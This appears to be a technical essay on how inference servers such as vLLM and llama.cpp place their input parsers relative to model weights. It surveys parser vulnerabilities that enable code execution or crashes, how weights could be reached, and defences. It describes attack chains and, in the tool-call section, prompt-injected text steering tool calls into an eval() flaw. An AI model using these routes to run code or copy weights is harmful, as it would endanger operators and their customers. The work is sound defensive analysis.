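# Running input parsers in the same process as model weights

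## Where input parsing runs in an inference server

An inference server is a program that accepts requests over a network and runs a trained model on them. vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and llama.cpp are open-source examples. A company that offers a chatbot or a document-reading service typically puts one between its customers and the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the model's arithmetic.

The model is a large collection of learned numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without help from the company that trained it. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* gives their size as roughly 810 gigabytes for a model with 405 billion parameters. The weights are ordinary data, and a program on the server has to load them to run the model.

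An inference server can run several parsers between the customer and the weights. "Parser" here means any code that interprets input a stranger controls, directly or through the model's output. A language model takes in and puts out tokens, integers that each stand for a word or a piece of one, and a tokenizer converts text to tokens and back. If the customer sends a photo or a recording, a media decoder turns the compressed file into raw pixels or sound samples. If the customer wants the answer in a fixed format, a grammar engine compiles a description of that format and allows the model to generate only tokens that fit it. If the model can call outside functions, such as a price lookup or a search, a tool-call parser extracts the calls from the model's output.

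Parsers for complicated formats have a long record of security flaws. In the worst case, a flaw lets the sender of a malformed input run their own code in the server process that contains the parser. A process is a running program with its own memory, which other processes cannot read by default except through the operating system. Code within the same process has no such barrier, so an image decoder and a billing routine that share a process can read and overwrite each other's data, even if their programmers never intended it.

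While the server runs, the weights sit mostly in the GPU's own memory, but the process that loaded them can have the GPU driver copy them out again. Code running in that process can therefore get the weights, so it matters which parsers run there.

llama.cpp does all its input parsing in the same process as the model weights. vLLM's online server parses input in a separate process, with one exception that is easy to miss.

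### One request through vLLM

vLLM's online server consists of three main kinds of process. The API server process handles web requests, tokenizes text and loads media. The engine core process decides which requests run next and manages the cache of attention state, the intermediate results that spare the model from recomputing earlier tokens. Each GPU worker process loads the weights, or its share of them, and runs the model on one GPU.

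When vLLM splits one model across four GPUs, an arrangement called tensor parallelism, it starts six processes: one API server, one engine core and four GPU workers. Running four copies of a model on eight GPUs, with two GPUs per copy, takes 17 processes: four API servers, four engine cores, eight GPU workers and a coordinator that balances load among the copies. vLLM's developers split the program this way for speed.

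Suppose a customer's program sends the four-GPU server a chat message that asks for the total on a receipt. The message includes a link to a photo of the receipt, the definition of a currency-conversion tool, and a JSON schema, which is a machine-readable description of the fields the answer must contain.

The API server receives all of this as one block of JSON and parses it. A chat template, a short script that comes with the model, merges the messages and the tool definition into a single string with markers that show who is speaking. The tokenizer turns that string into token IDs.

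The same process downloads the photo. By default, according to vLLM's *Environment Variables*, it waits up to five seconds for an image, follows redirects, and loads media on eight threads. Before decoding the image, it checks that the image is within a limit of about 179 million pixels, because a small compressed file can expand into gigabytes. Model-specific code then resizes the decoded picture and converts it into an array of numbers. Audio and video go through similar steps with their own decoders. The default for video is OpenCV, a large computer-vision library.

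The API server also does a first check of the schema. Code quoted in a vLLM forum thread, *General questions on structured output backend*, calls a validation routine for whichever grammar library the server uses before the request goes any further. Some grammar code therefore runs in the API server, even though the main grammar engine runs elsewhere.

The API server then packs the token IDs, image array, schema and sampling settings into a message and sends it to the engine core through a local socket. Gordic's *Inside vLLM*, based on code from August 2025, describes a thread in the engine core that unpacks the message and queues the request. Unpacking is a form of parsing, so the engine core still interprets structured input from the API server, even though it never receives the photo's original file.

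The engine core then compiles the grammar. In vLLM's published code, it sets up the component that runs the model and then a structured-output manager. The manager passes each schema to one of four grammar libraries (XGrammar, Guidance, Outlines or LM Format Enforcer) and normally compiles it in a background thread while the request waits. The manager relies on the API server's earlier check. According to a comment in the code, the request is already valid by this point, and handling for failed XGrammar compilations still has to be written.

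Tool definitions can also reach the grammar engine. AWS's *Structured Outputs and Tool Calling*, a guide to running vLLM on Amazon's Trainium chips, describes how vLLM converts tool schemas into output constraints. The currency tool in the example may therefore pass through the chat template as text, the grammar engine as a constraint, and later the tool-call parser as a pattern to look for.

Once the grammar is compiled, the engine core schedules the request into a batch and passes the batch to the four workers through a queue in shared memory. The workers run the image array through the vision part of the model and then the whole prompt through the language part. For each new token, the engine core works out which tokens the grammar allows, and the workers choose one of them. The workers handle only numerical arrays and internal messages, so they do not need to open a PNG file or read a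 JSON schema.

The generated token IDs return through the engine core to the API server. *Life of a Request in vLLM V1*, a code walkthrough on a personal site, also places their conversion back into text there. The tool-call parser needs text, so it runs after that conversion, in the API server. It reads the model's output, but a customer can heavily influence that output, for example by asking for a particular string in the prompt.

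If the operator lets clients send prompt embeddings, which are arrays of numbers that take the place of text, the API server also needs a tensor loader to rebuild those arrays from the bytes it receives. Many recent models write out their reasoning before the answer, and a reasoning parser finds where the reasoning ends. The engine core has its own copy of that parser because it starts enforcing the schema at that point. It also loads its own tokenizer, which the grammar libraries need to relate tokens to characters. The engine core doesn't tokenize prompts with it, because the API server has already done so.

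On the four-GPU server, tokenizing, media decoding and the grammar engine all run outside the processes that hold the weights. The grammar engine is closer to the weights than the media decoder is, because it runs in the engine core, the process that sends commands to the workers. The media decoder can reach the workers only through the engine core.

### One GPU, and offline use

The layout is different on a single GPU, which many deployments use. The *Architecture Overview* counts one worker process per GPU without exception, so its formula gives three processes for a one-GPU server (API server, engine core and worker), but the code starts only two.

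vLLM runs the model through a component called an executor, which has several versions. If the deployment needs only one GPU, vLLM's configuration code by default selects "uni", a single-process executor. That executor creates the worker as an ordinary object inside the engine core's own process, and vLLM loads the model there without starting a second process.

When the server uses one GPU, the grammar engine and the weights share a process. The engine is a third-party library, and it processes schemas from unknown users in the same memory space as the code that controls the model. The tokenizer and the media decoder run outside this process, in the API server.

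This conflicts with some of vLLM's own descriptions. The previous version of the engine, V0, ran the scheduler and the first worker in one process. vLLM's announcement of the current version, V1, presented their separation as an improvement that let workers operate the same way on one GPU and on several. The present code runs the scheduler and workers in separate processes only when there are several GPUs.

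The exception does not cover two one-GPU copies of the model started together as a data-parallel group. vLLM counts GPUs across all copies when it picks the default, so the copies get separate worker processes. An operator can also request the multi-process executor by name ("mp"), and vLLM will select it regardless of the number of GPUs. That should give a lone GPU its own worker process, with some extra communication.

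vLLM also has an offline mode, in which a programmer calls the model from a Python script through a class named LLM and no web server is involved. The script's own process then does the tokenizing and media decoding. By default the engine core still runs as a separate process, because the setting `VLLM_ENABLE_V1_MULTIPROCESSING` is on unless someone turns it off. With one GPU, that again makes two processes, with the grammar engine beside the weights.

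Turning off vLLM's multiprocessing setting removes the last process boundary, so the tokenizer, media decoder, grammar engine and weights all share memory. Gordic uses this configuration as a teaching example because a single process is much easier to follow in a debugger. vLLM also turns multiprocessing off automatically when an outside launcher such as PyTorch's torchrun starts one engine per GPU. Each engine then parses its own input in the same process as its part of the weights.

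Offline use can still expose input parsers to untrusted files. A batch job that captions a million images from the web decodes files made by strangers, even though nobody can connect to the script over the network.

### How other servers arrange it

SGLang, a competitor of vLLM, also tokenizes text and decodes media in its main server process. It runs a separate scheduler process for each GPU, which also contains the model. The grammar engine is part of the scheduler, so it shares a process with the weights regardless of the number of GPUs. Another process converts output tokens back into text.

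llama.cpp, a C++ program popular for running models on personal computers and small servers, does everything in one process. Its server fills in the chat template, tokenizes, decodes images and audio, compiles grammars, runs the model and parses tool calls, all in one memory space. TensorRT-LLM, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is nearer to SGLang: a front-end process tokenizes, and worker processes run the model and apply the grammar.

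| Server and set-up | Tokenizer and media decoder run in | Grammar engine runs in | Request parsers in the same process as the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM server, several GPUs | API server | Engine core | None |
| vLLM server, one GPU | API server | Engine core, which contains the worker | Grammar engine, reasoning parser |
| vLLM offline, one GPU, default | The user's script | Engine core, which contains the worker | Grammar engine, reasoning parser |
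| vLLM offline, one GPU, multiprocessing off | The user's script | The user's script | All |
| SGLang | Main server process | Scheduler, which contains the model | Grammar engine |
| TensorRT-LLM | Front-end process | GPU worker | Grammar engine (probably) |
| llama.cpp | The single server process | The single server process | All |

The vLLM rows follow its 2026 code and default settings. The other three rows describe how those projects worked in 2025, and the TensorRT-LLM row is the least certain. Process layouts change quickly and sometimes without notice, as with vLLM's one-GPU default, so operators should check the release they use before relying on these rows.

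Rewriting a parser in another programming language does not move it to another process. vLLM includes an optional front end, off by default, written in Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors. When an operator turns it on, the front end replaces the Python API server processes but does not move the grammar engine.

### What a parser and the weights can share

A parser and the weights can share four things, the first of which is a process, and a deployment can separate them at any of these levels.

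A parser is closest to the model weights when it shares memory with them. Code in the process that holds the weights needs no further permission to use them. Separate processes share only the memory regions that both sides have deliberately opened to each other, such as the queue between vLLM's engine core and its workers.

The next level is the operating-system user or the container, where a container is a packaged environment with its own view of files and processes. Operating systems grant most rights by user, so two processes that run as the same user in the same container can generally open the same files. The weights are normally stored on disk before any worker loads them. Depending on how the administrator has configured the machine, one process may also be able to stop the other or inspect it with debugging tools. A single `vllm serve` command starts the API server, the engine core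 and the workers, and child processes inherit their parent's user and container. Unless the operator arranges things differently, vLLM's media decoder therefore runs as the same user and in the same container as the workers that load the weights.

Two containers that run as different users on the same host depend on the same operating-system kernel and, if both can access the GPU, on the same driver. A flaw in the kernel or the driver can undo the separation between the containers.

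A parser on another machine shares only a network with the weights, not memory, files or a kernel. It must still be able to send requests to the engine, and it can reach whatever else the network allows.

vLLM supports that last arrangement in part. Gordic describes a deployment on two machines with eight GPUs each, where every machine runs two engines. One machine is "headless": it has no API server, and its engines receive their work over the network from the other machine. The other machine runs the API server next to its own two engines. Half of the engines in that deployment thus share only a network with the code that decodes customers' images, while the other half share a host with it, and by default a user account too.

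## What flaws in parsers have let attackers do

Flaws in inference servers' parsers have let attackers run their own code on the server, corrupt its memory and make it send requests into private networks. More often, the flaws have only let attackers crash the server or use up its memory, which interrupts the service but reveals nothing.

Most of the public record concerns vLLM, whose developers regularly publish short notices, called advisories, that describe a flaw and its fix. Most flaws also get a severity score from 0 to 10 and a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in an international catalogue.

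### Images, audio and video

CVE-2026-22778 let a stranger take control of a vLLM server by sending it a link to a video. When vLLM downloaded and decoded the video, the attacker's commands ran on the server. The attack combined an information leak with a memory error.

When vLLM received an image it could not read, it returned the image library's error message to the client, and that message included a memory address from the server process. Operating systems place a program's memory at random addresses so that an attacker who can corrupt memory does not know which address to target. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the leaked address cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight.

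The memory error was in third-party code. vLLM decoded video with OpenCV, which included its own copy of the FFmpeg media library, and that copy's JPEG2000 image decoder could write past the end of a buffer. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* lists the decoder error separately, as CVE-2025-9951. Red Hat rates the severity of the combined attack at 9.8 out of 10 because the attacker needed neither an account nor any action by a user.

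The attack worked on vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1, and only if the server ran a model that accepts video. A default vLLM installation has no authentication, and turning on an API key did not block every route, according to *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities. The attacker's code ran in the API server process, which does not hold the weights.

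vLLM 0.14.1 removed memory addresses from error messages, although GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* includes a later entry for response paths that still leaked them. Without the addresses, the overflow in the decoder is much harder to exploit, but fixing it requires correcting the decoder.

vLLM's developers disclosed another route from an image to code execution in October 2026. Pillow, the library that opens images for vLLM, picks a decoder from the contents of the file, whatever type the sender declares. It hands files in EPS, an old printing format, to a program called Ghostscript if the host has it. Corgea, a security company, lists the possible result as code execution through Ghostscript. The host also needs a vulnerable Ghostscript version, according to vuln.today's *Vllm*, a tracking page with machine-written summaries. The same summary adds that the reporters ran a command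 by calling the image loader directly, and only traced the path from a web request by reading the source. vLLM 0.32.0 fixed the flaw.

Pillow runs Ghostscript as a separate process, but that gives little protection here, because the attacker's commands would still run with vLLM's privileges.

A third flaw from the same month needed no memory error. A request could specify which revision of the model's own image-processing code the API server loaded. If the operator had allowed vLLM to run code from model repositories, and the attacker could write to that model's repository, the attacker could make the server run any Python code. Few attackers would meet both conditions. Version 0.31.0 fixed the flaw.

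Most media flaws are about size. CVE-2026-54233 affected the speech transcription endpoint, which limited the size of the uploaded file but not of the decoded audio. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54233* (2026), a 25-megabyte Opus file expanded to about 14.9 gigabytes of samples, roughly 600 times its original size. When an operating system runs out of memory, it starts killing processes. The API server is likely to be one of them, and the requests of every customer connected to it would fail. The attacker needed an account. Version 0.23.1rc0 fixed the transcription endpoint, but chat messages with audio stayed exposed until 0.24.0.

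Video has a similar problem, because a request can influence how many frames the server decodes. In one case that GitLab lists, 74 extra bytes of JSON raised the API server's peak memory about sixfold, to more than 13 gigabytes. In another, vLLM's default limit of 32 frames did not apply to videos sent as a series of JPEG images, so one request could contain thousands of frames.

Code that shares a process can also remove a limit by accident. The image library stores vLLM's pixel limit as a single setting for the whole process. According to vuln.today, code for the Nemotron-VL model family switched that setting off as soon as vLLM loaded the code, so the process decoded every later image without the limit. vLLM 0.25.0 fixed this.

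The code that downloads media has also had flaws. An inference server can often reach internal services that outsiders cannot. In server-side request forgery, an attacker sends the server a link to one of these services, and the server makes the request. vLLM's developers added a list of permitted hosts to prevent this, but the code that checked links and the code that fetched them used different libraries, which interpreted backslashes differently. A link to a forbidden host could therefore pass the check. The image and audio code for the MiMo-V2-Omni model skipped the checks and could also open files on the server's disk.

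A few flaws in media parsers only change the input the model receives. vLLM ignored the tag that tells a viewer to rotate a photo, and it mixed multichannel audio differently from ordinary playback equipment. An attacker could use such differences to get content past a human moderator, who would see or hear something other than what the model received. Running the parser in a separate process would not help, because these flaws don't cause crashes or let an attacker run code.

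### Tool calls

CVE-2025-9141 was a flaw in vLLM's tool-call parser for Qwen3-Coder, a family of programming models. The parser converts each named argument in a tool call from text into a number, a list or some other value. When it did not recognise an argument's declared type, it passed the model-generated text to `eval()`, the Python function that runs a string as program code.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) lists three conditions for the attack: the operator had turned on tool calling, the operator had selected this parser, and the argument's type was missing or unknown. In many deployments the customer supplies the tool definitions with each request, and so could meet the last condition. The customer then had to get the model to put the chosen code into an argument, which is not hard with a model meant to write code on request.

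Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* scores the flaw at 8.8 but does not call it critical, because an attacker needs a valid login. An attacker without a login might still reach the parser, since a model may read web pages and documents that other people wrote, and text in those can influence its tool calls. None of the advisories describes such an attack, but the parser would have handled the resulting tool-call argument the same way.

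The parser's source file, identified in Mend's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025), is part of vLLM's web-facing code, so the attacker's code would have run in the API server process. Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141* dates the parser's addition to July 2025 and both the disclosure and the patch to 20 August. The flaw affected only versions from 0.10.0 onward and before 0.10.1.1.

Other flaws in tool-call parsers have been milder. One parser stalled on certain text because of a badly constructed search pattern. Another, written in Rust, ran out of stack when given deeply nested brackets. Rust prevents many kinds of memory corruption, but not stack exhaustion.

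### Tensors supplied as input

CVE-2025-62164 was a flaw in how the API server rebuilds prompt embeddings that customers send. It involved sparse tensors, which store arrays that are mostly zeros by listing only the nonzero values and their positions. To expand a sparse tensor, the program allocates the full array and writes each value at its listed position. If the program doesn't check the positions, a value can land outside the array, in memory that belongs to something else.

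PyTorch, the library that vLLM uses for this, can check the positions, but version 2.8.0 turned the check off by default and vLLM did not turn it back on. According to GitLab, a malicious tensor could then cause a write outside the array, which could crash vLLM and might let the attacker run code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* describes this as possible code execution in the vLLM server process. The flaw affects vLLM versions from 0.10.2 up to, but not including, 0.11.1.

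The evidence for code execution is weaker here than for the video flaw, because the advisory calls it only "potential", whereas the reporters of the video flaw described a complete attack. But an attacker who can write a chosen value to a chosen place in memory can often take over the program, so the 8.8 severity score seems reasonable. The original fix only disabled prompt embeddings by default, according to GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), which left operators who needed the feature exposed.

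A tensor can also load correctly and still crash the engine later. Multimodal models can accept arrays of image embeddings in place of images. vLLM checked the number of dimensions in these arrays but not the size of each, so an array of the wrong size could pass through the API server and crash the engine. This worked even on models that were never meant to accept embeddings. The flaw dated back to version 0.5.5, which introduced the feature.

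### Text and token IDs

Ordinary text is the simplest input a server receives, and vLLM's published tokenizing flaws have mostly slowed or stopped the server.

CVE-2025-46560, a flaw in vLLM, made some prompts extremely slow to prepare. When a prompt includes an image or a recording, vLLM replaces a short placeholder with as many tokens as the model needs for that item. The code did this by repeatedly joining lists, copying their contents each time. Processing time grew with the square of the input's length, so a prompt ten times as long took about a hundred times as long. One customer could keep the processor busy while others waited. Version 0.8.5 fixed the flaw.

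Another flaw let callers override a setting so that the API server tokenized their text on the thread that handles everyone's requests. A large input then blocked the whole server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2012* (2026) suggests preventing callers from changing the setting. Chat templates caused a similar stall in 2026. vLLM ran customer-supplied templates in an environment that restricted what they could access but not how long they could run, so a template that never finished could block every chat request on the server.

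CVE-2026-44222 started in the tokenizer but caused a failure much closer to the weights. A model that accepts images has special tokens that mark where an image goes. If a customer typed the name of one of these tokens as plain text, the tokenizer produced the real token. vLLM later tried to look up the dimensions of an image that did not exist, and the lookup failed.

Pengyu Ding and Ziteng Xu of Ant Group found this flaw and reproduced it on vLLM 0.10.0. Corgea's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* explains that the error occurred in the code that runs the model. In some deployments the worker exited and stayed down until someone restarted it. A boundary between the API server and the worker would have let the input through, because it was a list of valid token IDs, which the two are supposed to exchange.

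An engine that receives only token IDs has less to parse, but it must still check that they are valid. In vLLM 0.22 and 0.23, an optional interface in the Rust front end accepted token IDs without checking that each one existed in the model's vocabulary. According to vuln.today, a single out-of-range ID could terminate the engine core until version 0.24.0 added the check.

The most serious tokenizer flaw on record is in llama.cpp (CVE-2025-52566). The tokenizer mixed up signed and unsigned integers when comparing sizes, which let crafted text overflow a buffer. Build b5721 fixed it in June 2025. The public description covers memory corruption, and an attacker would need to do further work to take control of the program. An attacker who managed that would already be in the process that holds the weights.

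### Counting the vLLM advisories

As of 23 October 2026, GitLab lists 37 vLLM advisories under 2026 and 18 under 2025. The table below sorts all 55 by the following rule.

Each entry counts once, even where two describe the same flaw. An entry belongs to a type of input if the fault lay in fetching, reading, expanding or checking that input. The outcome listed is the worst one the advisory presents as established, so "potential" code execution counts as memory corruption. The process listed is the one that was damaged. Advisories often use "worker" loosely, so unclear cases are classified by vLLM's current layout.

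| What contained the fault | Advisories | Outcomes | Process harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media files and links | 15 | 7 exhaustion, 4 forged requests or file reads, 2 misread content, 1 address leak, 1 code execution | API server (14), batch script (1) |
| Schemas and patterns for the grammar engine | 6 | 4 exhaustion or stall, 2 crash | Engine core |
| Tensors supplied as input | 5 | 3 crash, 2 memory corruption | Engine core or worker (3), API server (2) |
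| Text and token IDs | 3 | 2 exhaustion, 1 crash | API server (2), worker (1) |
| Tool calls | 1 | 1 exhaustion | API server |
| Web requests and their simple settings | 7 | 4 exhaustion, 1 crash, 1 information leak, 1 login bypass | Mostly API server |
| Messages between vLLM's processes or machines | 5 | 4 code execution, 1 data exposure | The receiving process |
| Model files and the code that comes with them | 4 | 3 code execution, 1 loading of unreviewed files | The loading process |
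| Caches, scheduling and GPU arithmetic | 9 | 3 crash, 3 data leak, 3 wrong or mixed-up results | Mostly engine core or worker |

The top five rows cover the parsers of media, schemas, tensors, text and tool calls. They account for 30 of the 55 advisories, and half of those 30 concern media. Twenty of the 30 describe only a crash, a stall or resource exhaustion. In 20 of the 30, not all the same ones, the damage occurred outside the engine core and the workers.

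Eight advisories describe outright code execution. Only the attack through the video flaw starts with something a customer put in a request. Four of the others start with messages between vLLM's own processes or machines, and three with a malicious model. Those seven generally require an attacker who can reach the server's internal network or get an operator to load a bad model, and an ordinary customer usually can do neither.

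The one-in-eight figure would change with a fuller list. GitLab's list omits CVE-2025-9141 and the October 2026 flaws in EPS images and processor options, all of which begin with request content and would raise the share. It also omits several code-execution flaws in model loading, which would bring the share back down, and CVE-2026-54233, a memory-exhaustion flaw in transcription.

AKAOMA's *vllm CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* counted 27 vLLM flaws in late March 2026, and vuln.today counted 113 by late October. It is more likely that more people were examining vLLM's code than that the code became four times worse in seven months, though the two sites may also use different rules. A parser may have many advisories just because researchers find it interesting, and media decoders are an obvious place to look.

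The labels are not reliable either. NVD classifies the video flaw as "Insertion of Sensitive Information into Log File", which doesn't indicate that the flaw led to code execution. One advisory for a crash still contains text from a reporting template that uses a code-execution flaw as its example, so a keyword search would misclassify the advisory.

The count also covers only one open-source project. Large AI companies run private inference servers, and outsiders cannot tell how many parser flaws are in them. The companies may have removed risky decoders, or they may use the same libraries without publishing the flaws they find.

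### Failures that need no malformed input

Nine of the 55 advisories concern caches, scheduling and GPU arithmetic. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this group deserves more attention. The study looked for failures in vLLM and SGLang using only well-formed requests.

A fuzzer is a program that generates large numbers of test inputs and checks for failures. The researchers' fuzzer, GRIEF, changes the timing of requests, whereas most fuzzers damage the input itself, for example by changing bytes in an image. GRIEF sends overlapping requests, cancels some, adjusts when the others arrive, and keeps the sequences that put the server under unusual strain. When an answer looks wrong, it replays the sequence and checks whether the difference could be normal variation between two almost equally likely tokens.

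Zhao and colleagues ran it for eight hours on each server with a very small model. They report 15 suspected vulnerabilities, of which the servers' developers confirmed 10. Two have CVE numbers. The breakdown by type adds up to only 13: seven in which one request could corrupt another's state, four severe slowdowns and two crashes. The developers confirmed all seven state-corruption findings.

One of those seven is CVE-2026-7141, in vLLM's cache of attention state. A request could pick up leftover data from another customer's request, causing the model to return a fluent but wrong answer. In a test with school arithmetic problems, the model correctly answered 87 when one question ran alone. When the researchers ran the triggering request alongside it, the model answered 63 in all ten trials, and the server reported no error.

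The attacker could not control what the wrong answer would be. When the researchers replaced the triggering text with two unrelated texts, the corrupted answers stayed identical to the last bit. This makes the flaw much less useful to an attacker than code execution, but customers would have a hard time noticing it.

Before the attack, eight simulated customers typically waited 12 milliseconds for the first token. A single attacker then sent the same valid request repeatedly, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the customers' requests received a first token, typically after 18.8 seconds. The server stayed up and recovered once the attacker stopped. Zhao and colleagues traced the problem to the engine core's main loop, which the operating system kept suspending.

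GRIEF also found a crash in SGLang after about two minutes. The crash required a particular mixture of requests for the base model and for adapters, which are small add-ons that specialise a model for a customer. SGLang handled each kind of request correctly on its own.

None of these three failures came from a media decoder, a tokenizer or a tool-call parser, so moving those parsers to another process would not have prevented them. The study shows that a server with perfect parsers could still mix up customers' data or stop working. It can't show what share of all serving failures are unrelated to parsing, because GRIEF never sends malformed input and so could not have found a bug like the JPEG2000 overflow.

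Some recent vLLM advisories describe failures that are hard to assign to either of the two kinds. One document-reading model crashed on an ordinary, valid image whose pixel values happened to cancel out to zero. According to vuln.today, the crash occurred in the engine, after the decoder had decoded the image correctly. With another model, about ten minutes of silent audio was enough to exhaust the GPU's memory.

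### Whether attackers have used these flaws

None of the advisories above reports an attack on a real service, and none mentions stolen weights.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. In June 2026, CVEfeed, another tracking site, counted no vLLM flaws in that catalogue, but it was tracking only four vLLM flaws. vuln.today's summaries, which run to late October, mention no confirmed exploitation either, and many of them state that the flaw is absent from CISA's catalogue. Working demonstrations are public for some flaws, including the video flaw, and attackers could build on them.

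The lack of reported weight thefts through parser flaws is fairly weak evidence that nobody has tried. CISA lists a flaw as exploited only when it has reliable evidence of an attack. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a company might not notice the theft, and one that did might have reasons not to announce it.

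## The case for keeping parsers in the server and hardening them

The case for keeping parsers in the inference server is that moving them out takes engineering work and adds new code to attack, while most of these flaws only interrupt the service and simpler controls can contain many of them. If the parsers stay, vLLM's API server continues to parse requests on the same machine and as the same user as the engine, and llama.cpp keeps everything in one process.

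### One program to run and debug

A single process is easier to debug. According to a forum thread, *[debug] how to step into python code in EngineCore process*, Python's usual interactive debuggers cannot step into vLLM's engine core because vLLM runs it in a separate process and redirects its input and output.

When work is split across processes, one can also die while the others keep running. A 2025 thread, *V1 Engine child process dies unnoticed; check_health() is a no-op*, describes an engine process that died while its parent kept sending it requests. According to the reply, vLLM had no reliable built-in way to detect this and restart the engine. Any process an operator adds, such as a separate parser, needs similar monitoring and a way to restart it.

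vLLM's developers have accepted these costs once already. The setting that gives the engine core its own process was off at first, according to vLLM's *Python Multiprocessing*, and is now on by default. They split the program for speed, though, so their choice doesn't tell us whether they would accept another split that only improved security.

### New interfaces to attack

A parser in another process has to send its results to the engine, which then has to parse them. Four of the eight code-execution advisories counted earlier describe attacks that begin with messages between vLLM's own processes or machines. GitLab attributes at least three of those four to pickle, a Python data format that can run code when a program reads it.

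Two advisories from 2026 describe subtler problems. vLLM's API server records which images the engine core has cached so that it doesn't send them twice. After a rejected request, this record could stop matching the cache, and a later request with the same image then triggered an error in the engine core. The other flaw affected an optional setup in which one service prepares a request and a second generates the answer. The second service accepted prepared image data from any caller, as if the trusted first service had sent it.

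These examples count more against careless interfaces than against separation. An engine that accepts only plain arrays of numbers doesn't need pickle. Keeping vLLM's current layout also would not remove the many internal channels it already has. *Security*, vLLM's guide for operators, describes traffic between machines as insecure by default and tells operators to put it on an isolated network. The cache disagreement is better evidence for the maintainers' side, because it came from an ordinary attempt to make a split server fast.

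### Crashes and the maintainers' priorities

Twenty of the 30 parser advisories counted earlier describe only service interruptions, which a restart usually fixes. vLLM's *Security Policy* rates denial of service as moderate and reserves its critical rating for flaws such as remote code execution by an attacker who needs no privileges.

llama.cpp's developers go further. llama.cpp's *Security Policy*, in a copy from March 2026, excludes denial-of-service bugs in the server from the list of valid vulnerabilities and asks people to report them as ordinary issues. ngxson's *security* (2026), a change to the project's policy that the developers adopted in January, had narrowed what they consider a vulnerability.

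Volunteers maintain llama.cpp "on a reasonable-effort basis" and ask for at least 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. They refer flaws in bundled third-party code, including image and audio decoders, to the projects it came from. Such a team may do more good by fixing known bugs than by designing and supporting a separate process for the parsers.

But llama.cpp's developers warn in their policy that the libraries that convert images and audio vary in security, and they recommend isolating the environment where inference happens. They advise against using llama.cpp's server at all if a model must face an untrusted network without such isolation. They therefore want a boundary around the whole program, and they leave the operator to build it. That boundary protects the rest of the machine from llama.cpp, but it does not protect the weights, because they are inside it with the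 parsers.

The case for keeping a parser in the server is strongest for ordinary text. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* tells Chrome developers either to sandbox a model or to convert complex formats into safe ones before they reach its process. It makes an exception for tokenizing text, which it does not treat as complex processing. The exception is reasonable for a well-tested tokenizer in a memory-safe language but riskier in C++, as the overflow in llama.cpp's tokenizer shows.

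### vLLM's input limits

vLLM's developers have answered many media flaws by limiting what a request can make the server fetch or decode. The table gives the defaults as of September 2026.

| What vLLM limits | Default | How the limit works |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts that media links may point to | Any host | The operator supplies a list of permitted domains |
| Size of one media download | 256 MB | vLLM stops the download when it passes the limit |
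| Size of one decoded image | About 179 million pixels | vLLM checks before allocating memory for the pixels |
| Size of one compressed audio file | 25 MB | vLLM checks before decoding |
| Length of decoded audio | 600 seconds | vLLM rejects longer recordings |
| Memory for decoded audio | 256 MiB | vLLM limits the samples that decoding may produce |
| Memory for one expanded embedding | 2 GiB | vLLM checks the declared shape before expanding it |

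Audio has both a time limit and a memory limit because an attacker can make a long recording appear short. A program calculates a recording's length by dividing the number of samples by the sample rate in the file's header, so writing a falsely high rate shortens the result. The memory limit still catches such a file because it depends on the amount of data, not on the header. A legitimate ten-minute stereo recording at 48,000 samples per second needs about 230 megabytes, which is within the limit. The recording that once expanded to 14.9 gigabytes would be more than fifty times the limit.

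The embedding limit deals with a more extreme version of the same trick, in which a sparse tensor of a few hundred bytes can declare the shape of an array of hundreds of gigabytes.

These limits apply to single items, but an attacker can send several. By vLLM's estimate, the largest permitted image takes about 680 megabytes once decoded. The eight default loading threads could decode eight of these at once, which would take more than five gigabytes. By default, a user can also request up to 16,384 separate answers at a time, although the guide suggests a limit of 64 or 128 for public services. The default settings therefore protect against extreme inputs, but provide little protection against a determined user who sends many valid ones.

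The list of permitted domains is the most useful control against forged requests, but it has no effect until an operator fills it in. The guide also recommends turning off redirects, because a permitted site could redirect vLLM to a forbidden one. Neither setting keeps malicious files out, since a customer can put a file's contents directly in the request.

Size limits have the same weakness, because a malformed image can pass all of vLLM's size checks and still trigger a memory error in the decoder.

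Switching off unused input types avoids this problem. vLLM lets operators set the permitted number of images, recordings or videos per request to zero, and it leaves prompt embeddings off by default. Dynamo, NVIDIA's system for coordinating inference engines, has a safer default because it rejects all media unless the operator sets the `--enable-multimodal` flag, which NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal* describes as a security requirement. A text-only service should switch off unused inputs before doing anything else in this section, but a service that reads customers' documents can't switch off the inputs it needs for them.

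Operators can also put a reverse proxy, a web server that filters requests, in front of vLLM. According to the guide, this is the most effective way to limit which endpoints outsiders can reach. vLLM's API key protects only some endpoints. For example, `/invocations` gives access to the same model without a key. A proxy can block that endpoint and limit how often each customer sends requests. But it will still forward a malformed photo from a paying customer unless it decodes the photo itself, which would make the proxy another parser.

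### Rewriting parsers in memory-safe languages

A memory-safe language prevents ordinary code from writing past the end of a buffer or using memory the program has already released. Rewriting a decoder in such a language, usually Rust, removes the kind of error behind the JPEG2000 overflow. This protection applies wherever the decoder runs and adds no new process to supervise.

llama.cpp has the most to gain. In Cyera's *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, published in August 2026, the security company describes an audit that found ten flaws in llama.cpp's C and C++ core, where programmers allocate and release memory by hand. They include integer overflows and uses of memory after its release. Two flaws in the server scored 9.2 out of 10, according to eSecurity Planet's *DEF CON 34*. Not all ten are parser flaws, but any code execution in that server would happen in the process that holds the weights.

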